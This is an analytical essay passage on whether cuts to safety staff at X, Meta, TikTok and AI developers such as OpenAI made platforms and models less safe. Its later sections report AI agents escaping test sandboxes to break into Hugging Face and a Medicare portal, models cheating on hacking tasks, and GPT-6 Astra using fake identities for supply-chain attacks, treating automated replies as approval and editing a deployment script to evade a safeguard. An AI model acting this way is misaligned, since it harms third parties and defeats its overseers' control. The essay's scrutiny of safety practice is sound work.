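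X's policies on data access also weakened the study, because the researchers lost their access while the work was under way. For 2023 they had ordinary posts from only one five-minute window a day, down from five windows, and they left out ordinary posts from December 2022 because that month's data were incomplete. To make the periods comparable, they discarded 80 percent of the ordinary posts from before December 2022. About 4.7 million ordinary posts remained, so this did little damage to the comparison. The larger problem is that researchers could not easily continue the series after June 2023.

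### Who else could have caused the rise

The rise in hate began shortly before Musk bought the company, so the layoffs that followed can't have caused the early part of it. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser moderation because Musk had said he would reduce it. They also mention the American midterm elections, which took place soon after the takeover.

Besides cutting staff, X reinstated accounts that Twitter had banned, including several influential ones suspended for promoting hate. The company told eSafety that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, which the regulator understood to be only the Australian ones, and had given them no extra scrutiny. Media reports put the worldwide number above 62,000. Only 194 of the 6,103, or about 3 percent, had been suspended for hateful conduct, although a few accounts with millions of followers could still have a large effect.

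In April 2023, X also removed protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. That month, a Bud Light advertisement with a transgender influencer led to a boycott and a surge of abuse. Transphobic posts rose more than any other kind in the study, from an average of 115 a week to 418, while racist posts rose by 42 percent and homophobic posts by about a third. These averages exclude each category's worst week, but the controversy and the rule change may have affected other weeks too.

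Many users also left Twitter for Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky. Their departure could have raised the share of posts that were hateful, but it can't explain why the number of hateful posts went up.

The staff cuts better explain why the rise in hate speech lasted than why it began. A burst of hateful posts from people testing what the new owner would allow might have faded if moderators had removed the posts and suspended the accounts as usual, but the higher level persisted until at least May 2023. However, a full staff enforcing the new rules might also have left many of these posts up, and the study has no comparison platform that changed its rules and kept its staff.

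Hickey and colleagues call the reduction of the safety team a "tempting explanation" but decline to name a cause. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was more confident, saying it was "almost inevitable" that a platform would become more toxic if it combined large safety cuts with thousands of reinstatements. Even if she is right about the combination, that doesn't show what the layoffs would have done by themselves. Cuts that affected some languages more than others could help separate the causes, but Hickey and colleagues studied only English, the language of about 31 percent of posts on X.

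Their findings on fake accounts are another reason for caution. The researchers looked for accounts that seemed suspiciously coordinated because they used identical strings of hashtags, shared unusually similar reposts, or posted at nearly the same times. They found no significant change in how much these accounts posted, although one might expect a surge after an 80 percent cut because detecting fake accounts is largely work for engineers. Randomly chosen accounts did look more like bots after the purchase, but a sample that gave more weight to active accounts showed no significant change.

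Tags for cryptocurrencies and stocks, which spammers often use, were declining before Musk bought Twitter and increased afterwards. The increase could be a sign of weaker spam controls, but cryptocurrency prices also fell for most of 2022 and recovered in early 2023, which could have produced a similar pattern at a fully staffed company. The evidence doesn't show that Musk kept his promise to defeat the spam bots, or that Twitter's defences against them collapsed.

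### X's claim that fewer people saw hate

Musk responded to critics in December 2022 by writing that hate speech impressions, the number of times users saw hateful tweets, "continue to decline, despite significant user growth". X later adopted the slogan "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", under which it would leave more hateful posts up but show them to fewer people. That could in principle make a platform's users safer even while the number of hateful posts rose.

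Outside researchers couldn't check the claim because they had no view counts from before the purchase to compare with later ones. Hickey and colleagues also point out that X's definition of hate speech could be quite different from theirs, since the company treats "cisgender", a standard term for people who aren't transgender, as a slur. For outsiders to check the claim, X would have had to publish its definition, its monthly view counts and a sample of the posts it had counted.

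The researchers used likes as a substitute. Hateful posts received 4,158 likes a week before the purchase and 7,066 after it, a rise of 70 percent (the paper's abstract calls this a "doubling"). Weekly likes on ordinary posts rose from 64.0 million to 84.6 million, or 32 percent, by the paper's totals, although its text gives the increase as 24 percent in one place and 4 percent in another. By any of these figures, likes grew faster for hateful posts than for ordinary ones. Likes per hateful post rose by 13 percent, a result of borderline statistical significance.

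This is evidence against X's claim, but likes and views can move in opposite directions. In posts from 2023, the rank correlation between the two was 0.61, well short of perfect. Suppose hateful posts got 10,000 views a week and one viewer in a hundred liked them, for 100 likes. If X then showed the posts only to sympathetic readers, views might fall by 40 percent to 6,000 while likes rose by 70 percent to 170.

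Total views are also a poor measure of harm to the targets. Replies made up 37 percent of the hateful posts in the study, compared with 28 percent of ordinary posts. A slur in a reply can hurt the person it addresses even if nobody else sees it, so X could have considerably reduced the total audience for hate without helping the people targeted in replies.

### Known images of child abuse

In 2023 researchers found a failure in Twitter's screening for known images of child sexual abuse, a finding that doesn't depend on how anyone defines hate. Platforms block these images with tools such as PhotoDNA, which turns each uploaded image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with a database of fingerprints from images investigators have already identified. The check is routine and automatic, so no moderator has to judge the image.

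Between 12 March and 20 May 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 40 known child sexual abuse images in about 100,000 tweets, according to Techdirt's *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material* (2023). The Observatory, which studied abuse of online platforms, checked Twitter's public posts with its own PhotoDNA system. The researchers did not look at the images. Their system sent the matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

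The number of matches should have been close to zero. David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, told the Wall Street Journal that the check was "one of the most basic things you can do" and "did not seem to be working", according to Catholic News Agency. The figures can't be extrapolated to all of Twitter, because the researchers were investigating accounts that sold such material and the tweets may not be typical. But even a few matches prove that the safeguard had let known images through.

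The staff cuts are a likely but unproven cause of the failure. An image-matching system needs few moderators, but it does need engineers who notice when an update breaks it, and X had lost most of its safety engineers by then. The Texas City refinery suffered a similar delayed failure after cuts to maintenance. But the scan began in March 2023, so it can't show when the fault started, and no public evidence establishes which component failed or whether a departed engineer used to look after it.

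The same Stanford investigation also found large networks of accounts whose owners claimed to be minors and sold sexual images of themselves. Stanford Law School's *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media* describes one network of more than 500 accounts with tens of thousands of likely buyers. Thiel (2023), in *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM*, reported that the main platform for these networks was Instagram, not Twitter. Instagram's owner, Meta, says it has 40,000 people working on safety and security, but this large staff evidently didn't stop sellers from finding buyers there. Thiel blames Instagram features that help the two find each other.

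Twitter appeared to fix the image-matching problem, but it also imposed new fees for the tool that researchers had used to monitor it, according to Catholic World Report's *Twitter fails to block some child pornography* (2023). The company had already lost many of the staff who might notice a fault, and the fees made it more expensive for outsiders to find one. The public would therefore be less likely to hear if the filter broke again, and a lack of later reports would be weak evidence that it was working.

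### Meta after January 2025

Meta is a useful comparison because it announced a change in how it enforced its rules, not a cut to safety staff. In January 2025 it said it would keep searching for illegal and very harmful posts but would rely more on user reports to find other violations. It also raised the confidence threshold its automated systems had to meet before removing content.

Meta had a reasonable motive. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimate that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when the company was removing millions of posts a day. Meta said it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Part of that improvement may have come from removing fewer posts rather than from judging them more accurately.

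Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of harmful content. The two exceptions, both on Facebook, were bullying and harassment, which rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, and violent and graphic content, which rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Meta called both increases small. They were small in absolute terms, but violent and graphic content became roughly 40 percent more common in a single quarter. Meta attributed the rise in violent and graphic content to people sharing more of it and to its own efforts to reduce mistakes.

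On one major platform, one kind of harm rose alongside a change in enforcement and some bad news stories. The proportional increase was about as large as the rise in hate on X relative to ordinary posts. The two measures cover different kinds of content, so the comparison is only rough. Still, the similarity makes it harder to insist that only mass layoffs could explain what happened at Twitter.

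The later figures for violent content on Facebook look alarming until one reads Meta's explanations:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistaken removals |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes to reviewer training and workflows |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
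| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The prevalence of violent content appears to have tripled in eighteen months, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a large part of the jump in 2025 to new training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples. If reviewers missed some violent content before those changes, the earlier figures were too low and the increase since 2024 is smaller than it looks. An outsider can't correct for this without having reviewers working under the old and new systems label the same posts.

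In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced another change in method, with AI tools helping to measure prevalence from the next reports onward. The next one, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), reports that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram. The fall in nudity and sexual activity may be real, which would be evidence that automation can do some safety work better than the system it replaced. But if similar models now both remove posts and label the samples used to measure prevalence, a kind of post that they fail to recognise will stay up without adding to the reported prevalence.

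Changes to the rules also make prevalence figures hard to compare over time. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that looser rules reduce the number of violations even when users see just as much harmful content, because prevalence counts only what the current rules forbid. Suppose that ten of every 10,000 views are of abusive posts, and the rules forbid all of them. If abusive views then rise to twelve but Meta's new rules permit four of those, the reported prevalence falls from ten to eight. To compare the two periods, reviewers would have to label samples from both under the same version of the rules. Meta could do this easily, and it would answer the critics better than another quarter of figures under the new rules.

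### What TikTok told Parliament

The British argument over TikTok's London cuts is mostly about what the company knew before it made them. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked about the work, the risks to users and the number of roles affected, according to MLex's *TikTok defends plans to reduce content moderation staff in the UK* (2025). Her committee also complained that greater use of AI "directly contradicts" what TikTok had previously said about the importance of human moderators, The Independent reported.

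TikTok told the committee on 7 November 2025 that its own analysis pointed to a "positive impact on user safety" from AI, and that third parties and specialist teams would also take on work. It did not provide the analysis.

According to Nation.Cymru, TikTok responded to the committee's complaint by saying that the moderation statistics it publishes every quarter showed it found over 99 percent of the content it removed before anyone reported it. That percentage can rise even when moderation gets worse. Suppose TikTok removes 99,000 harmful videos on its own initiative and another 1,000 because users report them, which gives 99 percent. If it then cuts the staff who read user reports, and 500 of those 1,000 reported videos stay up, the figure rises to 99.5 percent.

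The TikTok case would be a good one to study. According to the unions' open letter, published by the TUC, every redundancy was in the trust and safety team, and TikTok had announced an expansion with hundreds of new British jobs only three months earlier. The company was therefore probably not short of money, which makes financial trouble, a common rival explanation, a less likely cause of any later harm. The campaigners also called the cuts "an act of union-busting", which TikTok fiercely rejected, according to DIGIT.

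If TikTok tested the change beforehand, it could publish the tests. It would need to say which languages and kinds of harm they covered, how many rule-breaking videos the old and new systems each missed, and who checked the results. It could then repeat the tests after the staff had left.

### Moderator numbers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report twice a year how many people moderate content for users in the EU, broken down by official language. The reports must also describe the moderators' qualifications, training and language skills, and give indicators of how accurate the platforms' automated moderation is in each language. Meta has moved its own integrity reports to the same half-yearly schedule to match. Independent auditors check compliance with the Act every year.

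These reports make it harder to hide a cut inside a total. If a platform keeps 2,000 moderators overall but reduces its Dutch speakers from 40 to 10, readers can see the drop by comparing two successive reports. At X, an overall cut of 30 percent concealed an 80 percent cut among engineers. The Act's count of moderators would not reveal a cut like that because it covers only the people who review content, so a platform could lose most of the people who maintain its filters without changing the count.

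The number of moderators is also only a rough guide to how much work they do. A moderator who reads both French and German may count toward the total for each language. Part-time work, shorter contracts and higher daily quotas can change how carefully moderators read posts without changing their number. It is hard to tell how many English-language moderators spend their time on posts from outside the EU.

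To link the number of moderators to harm, a researcher would need a measure of harm in each language that doesn't depend on the moderators. Removals are unsuitable because they would probably fall along with the number of moderators. The main studies of Twitter don't help because their data end before X had to file its first report under the Act. eSafety's figures stop in May 2023 and those of Hickey and colleagues in June. A researcher could measure how common hate is in a dozen languages every six months and see whether it increases where the number of moderators falls.

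## Have AI developers that lost safety staff become less safe?

Australia's regulator could require X to state how many safety engineers it had lost. Outsiders mostly have to rely on news reports for the same information about AI developers. Few of the staffing changes in those reports were layoffs. More often, a company moved a safety team, merged it with another or dismissed a few people.

### What changed at OpenAI

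OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had the most reported changes. In May 2024 it dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems more capable than people. Both team leaders had just resigned, and one, Jan Leike, wrote that the company was putting new products ahead of safety. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its research teams. In October 2024 it broke up the AGI-readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI that could match people at most kinds of work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, later the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, said he was leaving to work more independently. OpenAI moved his colleagues to other teams.

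In February 2026 OpenAI reassigned the six or seven members of its mission alignment team, which explained the company's aims to employees and the public. OpenAI called this routine reorganisation, though critics could see it as the loss of a third safety team. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left by August, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

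A larger change came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Chen told staff in a memo that he was reorganising the teams because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026).

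In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain the danger. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team", and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Under the new arrangement, senior people in existing teams each handle one kind of risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that nobody disputes this, only whether it still amounts to a team. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, although Dent described the same change as "staff cuts".

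Around the end of September OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal design to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. Security officers examined the researchers' phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. OpenAI says the three broke its policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

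The researchers deny sharing secrets and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what OpenAI's investigators found.

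The dismissals could affect safety even if OpenAI is right about the policies. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's staff used this reasoning to investigate the attack on Hugging Face in July. The three researchers had been pressing the company to avoid designs that would hide it. If OpenAI adopts such a design because fewer people object, its investigators will have more trouble working out what a model did and why, and the detection rate could fall.

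David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety systems team, had helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*). Robinson saw far more of these launches than any outside critic, so his judgement deserves some weight. But he blamed a culture of haste and overconfidence, which a company can have however many safety staff it employs.

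### Meta and xAI

In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and employees of Virtue AI, a startup that made tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems and limiting what those systems can do. About four months later it let them go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, two of the three founders were due to report to an executive in Meta's superintelligence lab and the third to the head of a separate research lab.

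Whether Meta lost safety staff here depends on the starting date. It lost a specialist team compared with September, but nobody compared with May, before the hires. To tell whether the departure weakened any safeguard, an outsider would need to know what the group had finished in four months and whether anyone at Meta was still maintaining it.

The evidence about xAI is weaker. Half of its founders have left, but they weren't necessarily safety staff. Former employees have complained of missing safety standards, but xAI may never have done much safety work. If so, Grok's sexualised images of women illustrate the danger of doing too little safety work but aren't evidence about the danger of cutting it.

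### Counting safety staff from outside

Outsiders can try to count an AI developer's safety staff from profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. This works best for people with "safety" or "alignment" in their job titles, but an engineer who keeps test environments sealed off from the internet may be listed as a "software engineer", and Glaese's new title covers both research and safety. People also update their profiles late, or not at all when only their manager changes. A count of profiles would probably have missed the reorganisation of the Preparedness team.

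Job adverts describe the work a company wants done and sometimes who will supervise it. They are a poor guide to staff numbers, because ten adverts could mean that a team is growing or that ten people have just resigned. One advert may also fill several posts, and a company can leave an advert online after it has stopped hiring.

Names on research papers show who does publishable work, but often after a long delay. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning soon before they joined OpenAI, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. An analyst who used that paper to count OpenAI's safety researchers would have missed both of them. If a company stops letting its staff publish, they will also appear to have left.

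Journalists notice when a well-known researcher quits, but rarely when the company hires a replacement. News reports of five resignations in a year therefore don't show whether the team shrank, grew or stayed the same size. Company statements could include staff numbers, but companies choose what to disclose. OpenAI's reply about the Preparedness team named one manager and three areas of risk, but didn't say how many people were working on any of those areas.

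An analyst could estimate the number of safety staff from the overlap between two of these lists, a method called capture–recapture. Suppose 60 people at a developer have safety jobs on their profiles, 40 appear as authors of safety papers, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. However, people who publish papers are probably more likely to keep a public profile, so the estimate would be too low. The method also misses people who have neither papers nor a revealing job title, and these will include many of the people who run the safeguards.

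Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of workload. Suppose a developer has 60 safety staff and releases four models a year, so each release gets 15 person-years of work. If it hires 30 more people but increases its releases to 12 a year, each release gets only 7.5 person-years, even though the safety staff has grown by half. Mark Chen's memo suggests that OpenAI was under this kind of pressure. Hours of safety work per release, along with a list of the tests and who is responsible for each, would be more informative than headcount.

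### Did the staff losses come before the attack on Hugging Face?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. ABC News reports that they escaped the test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the site's servers, looking for information they needed for their task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

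The Preparedness team reportedly ended more than two weeks after the attack, so its end can't have caused the attack. The firings and Robinson's resignation came later still. Constantin's article treats the timing as central, and it is fair to criticize OpenAI for splitting up responsibility for catastrophic risks so soon after a serious failure, but that criticism is about how the company responded.

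It is harder to judge whether the merger of safety and research contributed to the attack. The press reported the merger on 10 July, the day before the attack began. A reorganisation can distract people for a few days, and perhaps somebody missed a warning because of it. But an OpenAI agent had already broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, so the company was having difficulty containing its agents before news of the merger.

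Only the earlier changes happened long enough before the attack to be plausible causes. The superalignment team might have developed better ways of supervising agents if it had had two more years. The Texas City explosion also came years after the first cuts, but investigators could connect those cuts to unrepaired gauges and a missing supervisor. The known failure at OpenAI was that agents got out of a test environment, and nobody has publicly connected any of the disbanded teams to that environment. To do so, an investigator would need to know who built the environment, who was supposed to watch the agents, and whether any of those posts were vacant.

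### Comparing developers

If losing safety staff caused these incidents, developers without such losses should have had fewer of them. The table compares reported staffing changes with some of the incidents that became public in 2026.

| Developer | Reported changes to safety staff | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teams split or merged, resignations, three researchers fired | Medicare portal in June, Hugging Face in July |
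| xAI | Half the founders gone, complaints about safety standards | Grok's sexualised images |
| Meta | Virtue AI hires let go after about four months | A breach |
| Anthropic | Some resignations, then about 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work | Breaches of three organisations in tests dating back to April |
| Google | No comparable loss reported | A breach in May |

All five companies had incidents, so the table can't show that losing staff made a difference. Five companies would be too few even if only the three that lost staff had had incidents. If staffing made no difference, that pattern would occur by chance one time in ten.

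The rows aren't really comparable either. Generating sexualised images is a different kind of failure from breaking into a computer system. The developers also differ in scale and press attention, and press attention affects which departures and incidents are recorded.

Safety testing can also cause incidents. The Anthropic breaches and the attack on Hugging Face both happened during cybersecurity tests. A developer that hires more evaluators and tests its agents more often on hacking tasks gives the agents more chances to escape. It could have more of these incidents than a rival that hardly tests, even if its models are safer once customers have them.

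The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has plenty of people who care about safety, yet it had such an incident itself. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to OpenAI, the agents had open internet access without explicit instructions about how they could use it, which may partly explain the incident.

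In that test, the developer with the longer list of staff losses did better. But AISI's totals don't show how many of the 122 runs each model had, and one bad run can contain several actions, so the counts of 17 and 2 could exaggerate the difference.

Another AISI comparison points the other way. The institute gave five models hacking tasks with clear rules and counted how often they tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports these rates:

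| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

OpenAI's models cheated somewhat more than Anthropic's (12.7 percent on average against 8.5), but didn't get clearly better or worse from one version to the next. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, the gap between the two developers is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among OpenAI's three models could be. The companies differ in staffing, training methods and many other ways, and AISI didn't design the test to separate these causes.

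### When incidents change the staff

Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after its incidents. Someone comparing developers at the end of the year might therefore find that Anthropic had both many safety staff and several breaches, although the breaches came first.

Anthropic moved the 150 engineers from other work, which shows a change in priorities but not new hiring. Better security should make it harder for an agent to escape from a test, but it would do less to keep a model from trying, which is a job for alignment researchers. Counting the engineers as "safety staff" would hide the difference between security and alignment work.

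Incidents can also drive safety staff away. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR carry out a limited investigation and assigned Korbak to work with it. Korbak says OpenAI later told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. If that is true, he might still have his job had the attack not happened. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned days after METR published its findings, which he described as a shock. The attack probably contributed to both departures.

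A study of AI developers should therefore measure staffing before each incident rather than at the end of the year. It should also record why people left, because some resign over conditions that already existed.

### Is GPT-6 Astra less safe than the model before it?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about two months after it merged safety with research. If the reorganisation had quickly weakened OpenAI's safety work, Astra might have behaved worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and one test by AISI seems to show that it did.

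Before Astra's release, AISI gave the models a security task in a simulated environment, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. It counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for this, and the targets were outside the scope of the test. Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

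To do this, Astra had to win the trust of a reviewer who checked changes to the software. It created fake identities, submitted harmless contributions and posted supportive comments from other fake accounts until the reviewer accepted the malicious code (Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*). AISI then rewrote Astra's instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

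Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. If AISI ran both models equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. With those counts, a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

A better rival explanation is that Astra is simply more capable. The rate of completed attacks depends on two things:

completed attacks per run = attempts per run × share of attempts that succeed

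Suppose both models try an attack in 32 percent of runs, and Sol succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts and Astra in 90 percent. Sol would then complete an attack in 6.4 percent of runs and Astra in 28.8 percent. Those figures almost match AISI's, even though the two models in this example are equally likely to try to break the rules.

Other tests confirm that Astra is a much stronger hacker than Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 63 percent success rate for Astra on the easiest tier of one set of real-world hacking tasks, compared with 14 percent for Sol. AISI built a hardened imitation of a company network, with no deliberately planted way in. Astra broke in on every completed run and Sol on none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

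Capability may not be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unauthorised attack activities more often than the older models. These include steps, such as creating fake accounts, that a weaker model might manage even if it couldn't finish the attack. Counting the runs in which each model tried anything forbidden would separate willingness from skill better than counting completed attacks.

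Astra's requests for permission are also hard to interpret. It often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking first makes a model safer only if a human supervisor reads the request and can refuse it. AISI also warns that Astra may have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result.

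In more ordinary work, Astra seems to behave better than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is much less likely to make unauthorised transactions, destroy data or get around controls, and is harder to hijack with instructions hidden in a web page or document. An article by the software security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, gives figures from a simulation of 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, and Sol's was about one per 740 if it did the same number of tasks.

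Some of Astra's 34 cases were alarming. In one, it used a service credential to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but it searched for credentials more often.

These results are compatible. Astra may break rules less often than Sol in everyday work but do more damage when it does, because it can carry out plans that Sol couldn't. A customer who edits spreadsheets might be safer with Astra, while the maintainer of popular free software might be in more danger from it.

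None of this clearly shows the effect of the staff changes. OpenAI had probably done much of the work on Astra before the July merger, and it changed both the model and its training between Sol and Astra. Isolating the effect of safety staff would require two versions of the same model, one put through the old process and one through the new. OpenAI could approximate this by having one team apply the old procedures and another apply the new ones to the same unfinished model, then comparing what they found.

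### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. It shelved the release after the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's safety work survived the reorganisation, because someone with enough authority acted on the test results even though delaying a flagship model is expensive.

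A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI held the model back because it was under scrutiny. By late September it had already been through the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, and AISI published its findings on Astra on the day of the Reuters report. Any company might have held back a model with the same fault in those circumstances. The decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do under less outside scrutiny, if only its own staff objected.

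One cancelled release also doesn't show how many faults the tests missed. If OpenAI had tested ten models and cancelled one, outsiders still wouldn't know whether the other nine had faults. The company could help outsiders judge by reporting every release its safety staff asked to delay, including those where it overruled them.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI said the public version had tighter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests and that wider access required extra security checks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those measures mainly address what users ask the model to do, but the reported fault in GPT-6.1 was that it went beyond what users had asked. Outsiders would need results for both versions on the same test to judge whether OpenAI had fixed that fault.

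### Does merging safety into research make it stronger?

OpenAI argues that the merger lets safety staff do more by involving them early. Mark Chen said they would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a serious argument. Evaluators who first see a model two weeks before its release can write a report or ask for a delay, but if they work with the researchers who train it, they may get a dangerous behavior trained out months earlier, when it is much easier to fix. Researchers can also come to avoid a separate safety team until they have to deal with it.

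The merger also fits a wider pattern at OpenAI of absorbing separate teams into other groups. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company broke up its robotics team in November and moved the staff into larger research and product groups. But a safety team is more likely than a robotics team to have to tell the head of research that a launch should wait.

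The main objection to the merger is that Glaese now answers for both research progress and safety, so she has to resolve conflicts between them, possibly before anyone above her hears of them. An independent head of safety could take the disagreement to the chief executive or the board. Dividing the risks by subject also means that, as Constantin notes, "no single team now holds the whole picture". For example, an agent that uses its hacking skills to escape from a test doesn't fit neatly under one subject. BP broke up its central process safety group in a similar way before the Texas City explosion, and the Baker panel found that the remaining safety staff had little influence on strategy.

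OpenAI could reply that Jain still oversees all three subjects. That would address the concern about seeing the whole picture if she has the time and information to combine them, but she reports to Glaese, so the concern about independence would remain.

The merger's critics also worry that staff will stop disagreeing openly with their managers. The evidence for this comes mostly from the dismissals. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and he doesn't say how many people told him this. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's research and safety staff would be better evidence, especially if the company had asked the same questions before July.

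OpenAI holds much of the evidence that could settle the argument about integration. For each release, it could disclose when safety staff first got access to the model, what changes they asked developers to make, and whether the developers made them. If the merger works as Mark Chen intends, safety staff should get access earlier and developers should make more of the changes during training. If critics are right, safety staff may get earlier access but have less success delaying a launch once researchers want to go ahead.

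Counting objections won't be enough to show whether the merger weakened the safety team. Suppose safety staff raised 40 written objections in the six months before the merger and 10 in the six months after it. They might have resolved more problems in conversation with researchers, or they might have kept quiet. Planting known faults in test models could show which, if an outside group also recorded how many of the staff's findings reached the person who approved the launch. If staff still found most of the faults but fewer of their findings reached that person, the merger would have reduced the safety team's influence but not its skill.

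## What do the documents and scorecards about a release reveal?

OpenAI knows which faults its safety staff found before a launch and what it did about them. Outsiders have to start from what a developer publishes, mainly the system card released with the model. Several groups also grade developers on their documents, and journalists often treat the grades as measures of safety.

### What a good system card lets a reader check

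The reader first needs to know which version of the model the developer tested. Developers may keep training a model until shortly before release, so results from an early version may not hold for the released one. A good model card identifies both versions and lists any tests that the developer didn't repeat on the released version.

The card should also explain how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, a process evaluators call elicitation. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to help. Testers can find out by using a version trained not to refuse, giving it tools, and letting it try many times. A reported failure means little without the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time will probably fail a single attempt but has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰).

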